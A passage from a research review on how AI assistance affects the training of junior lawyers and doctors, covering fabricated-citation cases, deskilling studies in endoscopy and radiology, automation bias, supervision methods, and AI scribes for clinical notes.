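The result still looks quite different from Shen and Tamkin's, whose programmers learned less about a library when they had an AI assistant. How people used the tools may explain part of the difference. The researchers told the law students to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, whereas Shen and Tamkin let people delegate everything. The law students were also practising something they had already studied for a year or more.

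In the revision task, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made careful wording vaguer, but he calls this speculation. Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Everyone revised with AI, so the study had no group revising by hand to rule this out.

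All of this happened within about three hours. No trial seems to have followed junior lawyers for months and then tested them without AI, so there is no direct evidence on never-skilling in law. Schwarcz thinks the effect on long-term skill is the biggest risk and says there is no data on it.

### What checking a citation requires

The best-known case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023. A passenger sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a response. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find them, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The two lawyers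 then filed texts that ChatGPT had written. One of these invented decisions begins as a claim over a death and turns, without explanation, into a claim over a missed flight. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Schwartz had practised law for more than 30 years, but he was new to ChatGPT and believed that it could not make up cases. He also worked mostly in state courts, and his firm's research database gave him limited access to federal decisions. Haste doesn't explain the mistake well, because almost six weeks passed between the airline's objection and the filing of the fake texts. Both lawyers had the skill to check, and either could have exposed the problem by looking up a single case in a law library.

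A federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career reportedly used AI to "catch up" on a filing in 2026, and later resigned, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Haste seems to explain that case better than inexperience does. Inexperience mattered more in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which a very junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases to the High Court in London. The judges did not accept her explanation of where the cases came from. But they decided against contempt proceedings partly because she was so junior, and said there were questions about how others had trained and supervised her. A few notorious cases can't show whether juniors or seniors make this mistake more often.

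Invented cases are a weak argument that lawyers need years of practice, because a lawyer can check in a database whether a case exists in a minute or two. It is harder to tell whether a real case supports the point, because someone has to read it. It is harder still to notice that a draft leaves out the case the other side will rely on, because there is no error in the text to find.

Beginners can learn some kinds of checking quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review debt cases in which the defendant had never responded. Each student checked 12 case files against a list of legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per file. Half saw an AI system's recommendations, with links to the evidence. These students were 6.0% more accurate than the others and 25.9%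 faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but sometimes showed automation bias by accepting its mistakes on points that students without AI got right.

Even without AI, the students rejected 8 of the 11 files with defects serious enough to defeat the case, compared with 9 of 11 with AI. The Los Angeles court that had handled the real cases granted every request in a random sample, including six with such defects. Its staff had about four minutes per case and no checklist like the students'. Novices can apparently do useful checking with enough time and a good checklist, but these students relied on one that someone who knew the field had to write.

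More complex work is harder to reduce to a list. Zhang and colleagues report that on a test built by the legal AI company Harvey, the best system met every requirement on about 25% of tasks in October 2026, up from about 7% in May. In a separate evaluation on the same test, the best model met about 83% of the individual requirements. A lawyer checking such work has to find the roughly one requirement in six that an otherwise good memo misses. If systems keep improving at this rate, there may soon be far fewer errors, but those that remain will probably take the most experience to notice.

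### What firms, schools and regulators did

Some firms began paying for juniors' practice themselves. The large American firm Ropes & Gray let first-year lawyers spend up to 20% of their 1,900-hour annual target, or 380 hours, on AI training and simulations, according to the AI Lawyer blog, which cites a Reuters report from November 2025. At $500 an hour, the firm would forgo as much as $190,000 per junior, but only if clients would have paid for all that time.

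How firms divide those hours is probably quite important. Roberts and Wilkins think people can learn to use AI well in weeks or months, while legal judgment takes years. Chen and Bao's ten-minute lesson also suggests that people can learn the basics of the tools quickly. Simulated matters are therefore likely to be the more valuable use of the time, especially if an experienced lawyer corrects the work.

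Other firms took on fewer beginners. The Australian firm MinterEllison cut its graduate intake in May 2026, and LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4* called this the loudest version of a calculation that every firm was making. That seems exaggerated even for Australia, since *How AI is changing the way BigLaw firms are training graduates* (Taylor, 2026) found in August that graduate hiring was "relatively resilient" at many major firms there. For most of those graduates, missing out on practice is a greater danger than not being hired.

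Despite his results, Schwarcz bans AI for his first-year students and gives them exams where they cannot use it. He wants them to learn to question arguments before they use AI to produce them, and thinks training in AI should start in the second year. He admits he has no data to support this order. He also suspects that many law firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development, which would leave more of the training to law schools.

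Regulators' rules mostly cover how lawyers use AI rather than how juniors learn to work without it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, tells lawyers to understand what their AI tools can and can't do, to check the output as closely as the task requires and to supervise colleagues who use them. It also says a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent instructing the tool and reviewing the draft, but not for the time the tool saved. The Texas ethics committee took a similar position in 2025. These rules make lawyers responsible for checking AI output but don't require firms to give juniors the practice that would make them good at it, and the billing rule takes away income that might have paid for that practice. Reformers have proposed a legal education fund, financed by a small percentage of revenue from legal services, but it would need law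 schools, employers and state regulators to act together.

### The case that juniors gain

Document review is the easiest of the old tasks to give up. American courts accepted software that sorts documents by relevance as early as 2012, and firms sent much of the work to cheaper contract lawyers. Many lawyers who have joined big firms since then have done less of it than their predecessors. Nobody seems to have shown that this made them worse lawyers, though it isn't clear whether anyone has studied the question.

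Tom Martin, who teaches law, calls the idea of a training crisis "a category error" in *When AI forces us to rethink how we train junior lawyers*, because it assumes that AI will replace existing tasks and leave the rest of legal work unchanged. The Australian firms in Taylor's article say that graduates still do research, drafting and due diligence, but move on sooner to complex analysis, client work and strategy. Feng (2026), a junior lawyer in Canada, writes in *I thought AI would take my legal job* that AI gave her a better job.

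If this is right, juniors are better placed than Lave's butchers' apprentices were. But firms have an interest in telling recruits that the job has improved, and one junior's satisfaction doesn't show that the rest are satisfied. Clients may also refuse to pay for a junior to sit in on meetings, and a junior who hasn't read the contracts may have little to contribute there.

AI could also explain some of what busy partners don't. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a study in which law professors often preferred AI tutors' answers to ones written by people. Such tutors should help a junior who is too embarrassed to ask what a term means, but they are less help with the force majeure clause, which the junior didn't know to ask about.

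Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers* argues that cheaper legal services will create more work, including for juniors, because hourly rates have priced some clients out of legal help. The figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper give this only limited support. American households' spending on legal services was 12% above its earlier trend in 2025, but it had already risen well above trend in 2021, before ChatGPT. The share of federal civil cases (other than prisoners' petitions) in which someone represented themselves reached 16.8%, after nearly two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. People are therefore meeting some of the new demand themselves, without a lawyer.

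The evidence that midsize firms are gaining work is stronger. Their hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of 2025, as corporate clients moved routine and moderately complex matters to cheaper firms. Beginners can learn from such matters, so a graduate might now get more practice at a midsize firm than at a famous one. But cheaper firms may also automate faster. Among 41 firms whose junior lawyers had rated their firm's use of AI, those with lower revenue per lawyer tended to have integrated it further.

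## Doctors in training and AI diagnosis

Trainee doctors find out more often than junior lawyers whether their judgments were right. A biopsy can show within days whether a lump was cancer, while a lawyer may never learn whether a clause would have held up in court. Many researchers have measured how well doctors diagnose with AI, but few have then tested how well trainees diagnose without it.

### How trainees learn to diagnose

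A radiology resident usually looks at a scan first and drafts a report. A senior radiologist then reviews the scan and corrects the draft, and surgery or further tests may later show which of them was right. On a general ward, the resident questions and examines the patient, lists the possible diagnoses and proposes a plan for a senior doctor to challenge. Over the next few days, the patient's progress gives both doctors more evidence.

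Doctors who see enough cases build up what researchers call *illness scripts*, which link who gets a disease, what it does to the body and how it appears in patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes experts as moving between quick recognition and deliberate checking. Some of their knowledge is tacit. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. A trainee in emergency medicine said that experience gave people "a bit of instinct and gut to rely on".

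Endoscopists learn with a supervisor beside them. In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, especially *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme based on European criteria, with a theory course, a month of observation, practice without patients and at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. A laboratory examines the polyps that trainees remove, so the trainees learn whether they judged them correctly. They hear much less about the polyps they miss. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, and supervisors can point out only the ones they notice.

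### One chest X-ray, read in two orders

Suppose a resident reads the chest X-ray of a 62-year-old smoker with a cough and fever. A white patch low in the right lung looks like pneumonia. A small nodule high in the left lung is partly hidden by the collarbone.

Working alone, the resident reports pneumonia and an otherwise clear chest. The supervisor points out the nodule, and a CT scan and biopsy show early lung cancer. The resident realises they stopped looking after finding the pneumonia, a well-known mistake that radiologists call *satisfaction of search*. Next time, the resident will probably check behind the collarbones.

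Suppose instead that software has drawn boxes around both findings before the resident opens the image. The report is correct, the supervisor signs it and the patient gets the same CT scan. But nobody knows that the resident would have missed the nodule, so nobody corrects the habit behind that mistake. If the software had boxed only the pneumonia, the resident might have searched the rest of the image less carefully than with no boxes. The supervisor might have caught the error, but the same boxes could have made the supervisor's search less careful too.

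The resident could learn from the same software if its findings stayed hidden until they had saved their own reading. A box around the nodule would then correct that reading within seconds. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would lose only the time the resident spent on the first reading.

Other specialties have the same problem. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes a hypothetical case in which software classifies a complex fracture and recommends how to fix it before the resident has proposed anything. The resident could become "highly proficient at verifying an answer without learning how to generate one". *When technology advances faster than competence* (da Silva, Cordioli and colleagues, 2026) describes an obstetrics trainee who waits for an algorithm's risk score before judging a patient, because waiting has worked well enough before.

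How well someone can check answers they couldn't produce probably depends on the task. Sánchez points out that a doctor can check a polyp that AI has boxed by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis for a complicated patient takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This might explain why GPT-4 helped doctors so little in a trial by Goh and colleagues, though the trial did not test the reason. The 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done better on these cases by copying the model's answers, which counts against the assumption that human checking improves AI output. However, written cases leave out examining the patient and deciding what to ask, which are a large part of what residents have to learn.

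### Experienced endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI weakens doctors' skills is a study of deskilling that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish endoscopy centres had introduced software that flags possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Sánchez sets out the study's figures.

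The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Before the software arrived, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

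All 19 doctors were experienced and had learned to find polyps without AI, so the study is not evidence of never-skilling.

The study was also observational, and other things may have changed over those six months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so hurrying cannot be ruled out. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced lesions fell significantly.

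The point about advanced lesions is fairly weak, because Orzeszko's group found advanced adenomas in only about 5% of colonoscopies, and at that rate a study of this size could easily miss a drop of a fifth. The difference between the patients is a more serious problem. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some characteristics, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded.

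A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant.

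The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with some patients when researchers measured their performance without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to draw a box may search less actively on the next patient, then return to normal once the boxes are gone for good. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of skill, though it would still harm patients when the software was off.

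### When the AI is wrong

Beginners seem more likely than experts to accept an AI system's mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

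Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of those images wrong. The effect may differ in size in hospitals, where AI systems are wrong far less often and patients depend on the answers. But people may also be less alert to errors when errors are rare.

AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, the readers typically caught 71% of a set of cancers when working alone, but 39% when using AI that had missed them. Seow found the same omission error among novice accountants, and the resident would face the same problem if the software had boxed only the pneumonia.

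Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each person first said whether anything was wrong, then saw an AI's answer and could change their mind. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants together. The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, and each person saw only three of those examinations. Its advice improved accuracy overall but did not help students with images that showed an injury or disease.

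The fall is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, perhaps because people had to commit to an answer first. But the mammography figures compare images with right and wrong suggestions, while Rainey and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after seeing the AI's. The studies also differed in their images, their tasks and how much participants trusted the AI.

Residents also change few of their answers when they have read the images before seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read 112 mammography examinations alone. Four weeks later, they saw the images again, along with their own earlier readings and the AI's output, and changed their rating in 9.7% of cases. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the residents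 rated 72.0% as suspicious the first time and 82.3% the second. Nobody did a second reading without AI, so some of that gain could have come from looking twice.

Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the case for having trainees read first rests mostly on reasoning about how people learn and on a loose comparison between experiments. It is a good case, and researchers could easily test it.

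### Learning the AI's mistakes

If a trainee accepts an AI's wrong answer and comes to believe it, the mistake will recur when the trainee works without the AI. Medical educators call this *mis-skilling*. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines it as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour by AI errors or bias, and lists it alongside deskilling and never-skilling.

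Suppose the chest X-ray software often marks the shadow of a nipple as a lung nodule. An experienced radiologist would look for a matching shadow on the other side, or ask for another image with small metal markers on the skin. A resident who has seen the software box these shadows fifty times, without anyone objecting, may start to call them nodules too. Without the software, a never-skilled resident would have no idea what the shadow was, while this mis-skilled resident would answer confidently, so a supervisor might take longer to notice the problem.

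Never-skilling happens mainly during training, but mis-skilling can happen at any stage. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that an experienced clinician may know little about a particular condition and learn an AI system's errors about it as readily as a student would.

There is evidence that trainees accept wrong answers from AI, but little on whether they learn them. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed errors in a language model's answers to clinical scenarios. AI-written teaching material can also contain errors. According to Sánchez, experts judged 56.0% of the illness scripts GPT-4 wrote for 184 diseases good enough for teaching, 15.8% inadequate, and the rest partly deficient. Newer models would presumably do better. To establish that trainees learn mistakes from AI, known as mis-skilling, researchers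 would have to show them a consistent error and then test whether they repeated it when working without the AI.

Senior doctors pass on mistakes too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or from a human expert. But a resident usually works under several senior doctors, who are unlikely to share all the same blind spots, while one software product may give every resident in a hospital the same wrong answer.

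### Trainees tested without AI

There is very little evidence on never-skilling itself. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study of doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI, the Polish one. The search missed at least the Norwegian trial and the study by Orzeszko and colleagues, both of which included less experienced doctors. Neither found that AI had harmed these doctors. No study appears to have followed trainees who had AI from the start of their training through to independent practice and compared them with trainees who never had it.

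Seven of the 13 doctors in the Norwegian trial were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. But the doctors who did the most procedures in the last phase were those who had found more polyps from the start. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the gain from the first phase to the last almost disappeared. That comparison did not adjust for the patients, who tended to be older in the last phase and were less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which should have raised the rate. The estimate is also compatible with a true rate in the last phase of roughly 27% to 39%, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

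The last phase also came about 17 months after the first, on average. We might expect doctors at this stage to improve over that time, so an unchanged rate could mean that AI had slowed their learning. Or they may have had little left to learn, since other research has found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies. The trial had no group that worked unaided during those months, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

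Orzeszko and colleagues did have a comparison group. In Kraków, they studied three doctors who had trained with polyp-detection software and three who had trained without it, looking at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall, more often (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's constant alerts taught the AI-trained doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. That is plausible, because the software may have flagged polyps that both the trainee and the supervisor would have missed.

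This study, the most direct test of never-skilling in endoscopy so far, found evidence against it. But it compared only three doctors with three others, however many patients they saw. Trainees' detection rates vary from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good or bad doctor could account for a gap of five percentage points. The researchers also used past records and did not randomly assign the doctors to a type of training.

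In the randomised study *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, students had one hour of teaching on how to spot decay between teeth, either with AI software or in the conventional way. A day later, 79 of them read X-rays without AI, and the two groups scored about the same. One hour is too short to build much skill or much dependence on a tool.

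### What trainees gain from AI

Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that AI is more likely to build doctors' skills than erode them. Today's systems only assist, they say, so doctors have to review each suggestion and learn from doing so. They compare AI to the calculator, which freed mathematicians for harder problems. But they accept that never-skilling, in which trainees never acquire a skill in the first place, is a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

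Trainees often gain more from AI than experts do. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, senior residents caught 55.4% of cancers without AI and 64.1% with it, while consultants improved only from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But a Danish colonoscopy trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a significant benefit for experts and not for less experienced doctors.

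These results are about assisted performance. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025) by Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, the main study that Oettl and colleagues offer as evidence of upskilling, also measured this. Eight residents scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. With AI, they made fewer errors, agreed with one another more and stayed alert to the AI's mistakes. That is good for patients, but it doesn't show that the residents became better at scoring X-rays on their own.

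Better evidence of learning comes from studies that use AI to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review from November 2026, describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who studied with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points on a test afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The trial was too small to establish that software teaches nearly as well as an expert. But many trainees spend more time studying alone than with an expert, so self-study may be the fairer comparison.

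The amount of practice seems to matter. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of medical students. Students who trained with AI on 100 hip X-rays got better at finding fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. Those who trained with AI on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to detect many conditions at once.

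*Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in simulated settings, found that AI-assisted training was better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but not significantly different for assessment and diagnosis. AI teaching may therefore be a reasonable substitute when experts are short of time. It differs from using AI in a busy clinic, where the trainee's job is to get through the patient list.

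### Supervising trainees who use AI

In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour and colleagues describe DEFT-AI, a method for supervisors to discuss AI with a trainee who has just used it. The name comes from its steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. Hill explains the steps for teachers in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*. The supervisor first asks what the trainee thought and what they asked the AI, to separate the two lines of reasoning. The two then discuss the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and whether the trainee read the sources the AI cited. The trainee reflects on where they and the AI disagreed and which was right. The supervisor then teaches whatever was missing, about the illness or the tool, and ends with advice on using AI safely.

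The article also describes two styles of working with AI. A "cyborg" uses it at every step, while a "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI and keeps others. In both styles, trainees will get answers whose reasoning they can't retrace. Accepting such an answer takes a "leap of faith", and trainees should learn to stop and examine the answer before they accept it.

DEFT-AI needs no new software, and an experienced supervisor could start using it on the next ward round. But the first step works only if the trainee had their own thoughts about the case before seeing the AI's. A resident who opened the X-ray with the AI's boxes already on it can't say what they would have noticed without them. The method would probably work better if trainees had to record a reading before seeing the AI's output. Sánchez similarly recommends that doctors in general form their own hypotheses, treat the AI's output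 as one piece of evidence and look into any disagreement.

Supervisors may also know less about the AI tools than the people they supervise. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, see this as a problem for assessment and role modelling. UCSF is less concerned, and its *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) says teachers will need to learn alongside their trainees. That seems workable for learning the software, but it is less reassuring if a supervisor can't tell when a fluent answer is wrong.

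Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether DEFT-AI improves trainees' unaided skill or helps them catch AI errors. Its creators drew on more than 70 earlier publications, according to Medical Brief. Others have adopted it quickly. AAAAI (2026), the American specialty society for allergists, recommends it to doctors who supervise fellows, and *From authoring to editing* adapts it to AI-written clinical notes. This shows that educators find it sensible, but they could think so even if it didn't help trainees.

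Researchers have evaluated some training in how to judge AI output, with mixed results. *Beyond the Black Box* reports on a 30-minute workshop for residents in internal medicine. The share of survey respondents who felt confident about appraising AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% after it. The survey didn't test whether their skill had improved, and more confidence without more skill could make things worse. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

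Other proposals would keep AI away from trainees for a time. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting access until trainees have basic clinical competence, and then monitoring their skills over the years. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want regular practice sessions without digital aids, and accept that these will involve some inefficiency and risk. With real patients, that risk could be serious. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Radiology residents could avoid the risk by practising on old images for which the hospital already knows the diagnosis. That is harder to arrange in endoscopy, where the trainee has to steer the camera to find the polyp.

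ECG machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis, so doctors have had some practice working with automated advice. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed clinicians, one of whom said that ignoring the suggestion was "probably the first thing you get taught". A few said they read the tracing themselves before comparing their answer with the machine's. They could keep to this order because most of them thought the machine was unreliable. Many said they would trust future AI if it were accurate enough, even without an explanation of its reasoning. As the software improves, doctors will have less reason to read first for the patient's sake, and hospitals that want trainees to keep doing so may have to make the software delay showing its diagnosis.

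## Doctors in training and AI-written clinical notes

Nearly all doctors write notes after a consultation, recording what the patient described, what the examination found, what might be wrong and what to do about it. *Ambient documentation* is software that listens to the consultation and drafts this note. Many medical educators worry about trainees using it, even though it appears to replace only typing and so seems safer than software that makes diagnoses. They worry because trainees have traditionally worked out what they think while writing the note.

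### From the recording to the signature

The doctor gets the patient's consent to record the visit and starts the recording, usually on a phone. Speech recognition produces a transcript, a language model summarises it as a clinical note, and the draft appears in the patient's record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it, taking responsibility for what it contains. One such tool, Nabla, stores no audio, according to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025), so nobody can replay the visit to check the note.

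By 2026 these tools, often called AI scribes, were common. *From authoring to editing* cites one American health system that used them in more than 2.5 million consultations in a year. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, 556 practitioners had the software by January 2026 and used it for 64% of the notes it could have drafted (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, counted 1,295 users in a European system.

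Trainee doctors got access to AI scribes more slowly than senior doctors. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres until August 2025. About 25% of the senior doctors had received an AI scribe, compared with about 6% of the residents (37 of 670).

### Trials without trainees

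The UCLA trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual methods for two months. Doctors using Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to 24x7. Some of that saving would have happened anyway, so the reduction relative to the control group was 9.5%. DAX saved no significant time. Both AI groups scored somewhat better on measures of burnout and workload.

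In the Wisconsin trial, 66 practitioners received a different tool in three waves, in random order. They spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day, after the researchers removed extreme values. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, though professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The time saving may have been larger than at UCLA because the Wisconsin practitioners used their tool more. The median user had it draft 71% of their notes, while the UCLA doctors used theirs in about a third of visits.

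Neither trial provides much evidence about trainees. The UCLA trial excluded residents, students, and senior doctors who worked only with trainees. The Wisconsin practitioners had a median of 14 years in practice, and the researchers list no residents among them.

UCLA's doctors reported "occasionally" seeing clinically significant inaccuracies in the AI drafts. RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Raters who didn't know which notes were AI-written preferred the human notes in all five cases, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* (2026). But the clinicians had no other patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than the ones doctors write in a busy clinic.

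*From authoring to editing* cites research in which the most common error was leaving something out. Nothing on the page shows a beginner that something is missing, as with a case left out of a legal draft. In Wisconsin, an AI model gave 7,966 notes marks out of five. The lowest average was 3.97, for drawing information together, compared with 4.44 for accuracy.

### What writing a note teaches

A patient may mention dozens of facts in whatever order they come to mind. The person writing the note has to decide which matter and arrange them so another doctor can follow the reasoning. They then have to commit to a list of possible diagnoses, with the most likely first, and justify a plan. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, add that writing exposes gaps in what the trainee knows. A supervisor who reads the note can see those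 gaps too.

A lot of note writing is clerical, such as copying out a medication list, entering a blood pressure reading or adding the phrases that insurers want. A resident has probably learned all they can from these tasks within weeks. *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons* cites a survey in which surgical residents reported spending at least 30% of an 80-hour week, or 24 hours, in the electronic record. It would be hard to argue that all of that time is educational.

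The argument that writing notes helps doctors learn rests mostly on general psychology. *From authoring to editing* cites the *generation effect*, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. The classic experiments used lists of words, and remembering words is very different from diagnosing a patient. Residents also practise the same reasoning when they present a patient aloud to a supervisor, which they can still do when they use AI scribes. No study seems to have compared the reasoning of doctors who learned by writing notes with that of doctors who learned by editing them.

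### A cough that began at Easter

Suppose a resident sees a 58-year-old woman in the middle of June. She has had a dry cough "since around Easter, when my sister was staying", and it is worse at night. She has no fever or phlegm and gave up smoking ten years ago. In March, her doctor switched her blood pressure tablets to lisinopril. Her lungs sound clear, and the resident tells her it is probably a virus. The software drafts this:

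> Cough. 58-year-old woman with dry cough, worse at night. No fever or phlegm. Former smoker. Takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Lungs clear. Likely viral. Rest and fluids; return if symptoms worsen.

The draft matches the conversation but leaves out when the cough began. The patient has been coughing for about ten weeks, and a viral cough has usually gone after three. Lisinopril and related drugs often cause a dry cough, sometimes weeks after the patient starts taking them. An experienced doctor would put lisinopril near the top of the list of possible causes, followed by asthma and acid reflux. They would probably try a different drug and, because she used to smoke, order a chest X-ray.

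The resident heard her mention Easter and could add it to the note in seconds. But they would have reason to notice the date was missing only if they knew that a cough's duration helps to distinguish its causes. To connect her cough with the tablets, they would also need to know that lisinopril can cause one.

A resident writing the note alone would normally begin with how long the patient had been coughing, and counting the weeks might make the resident doubt that a virus was the cause. If it didn't, the note would read "cough for ten weeks, likely viral", and the supervisor would know what to teach. The AI draft makes the resident's mistake harder to see, much as chatbot-written code hid newcomers' confusion from open-source mentors.

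### Students and residents who used AI scribes

The missing date is a realistic omission. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) examined AI notes from an exam in which first-year Yale medical students interviewed actors playing patients. Only 8 of 47 notes said how long the symptoms had lasted in the opening section on the patient's main complaint, though this may have appeared further down. The researchers suspect the tool's instructions caused the omission, so the vendor could probably fix it.

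All 104 students first wrote a note themselves. The 47 who volunteered then received the AI's version and revised their own. Graders who didn't know which notes were which found little difference, except that the average score for the main complaint fell from 69 to 60 out of 100. Some students had apparently replaced a good opening with the AI's shorter one. However, the researchers compared ten parts of the note, so one result with *p* = 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

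Weak notes tended to improve and strong ones to get worse, as in the trial where law students revised memos with AI. Regression to the mean may again explain some of this. About two thirds of the students thought an AI note would make a helpful first draft, and more than half thought it left out important details. Only 21% thought regular use might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

This is reassuring about students who write their own note before seeing the AI's version, but in a clinic the AI draft normally comes first. The study also didn't test whether students wrote or reasoned differently on later patients.

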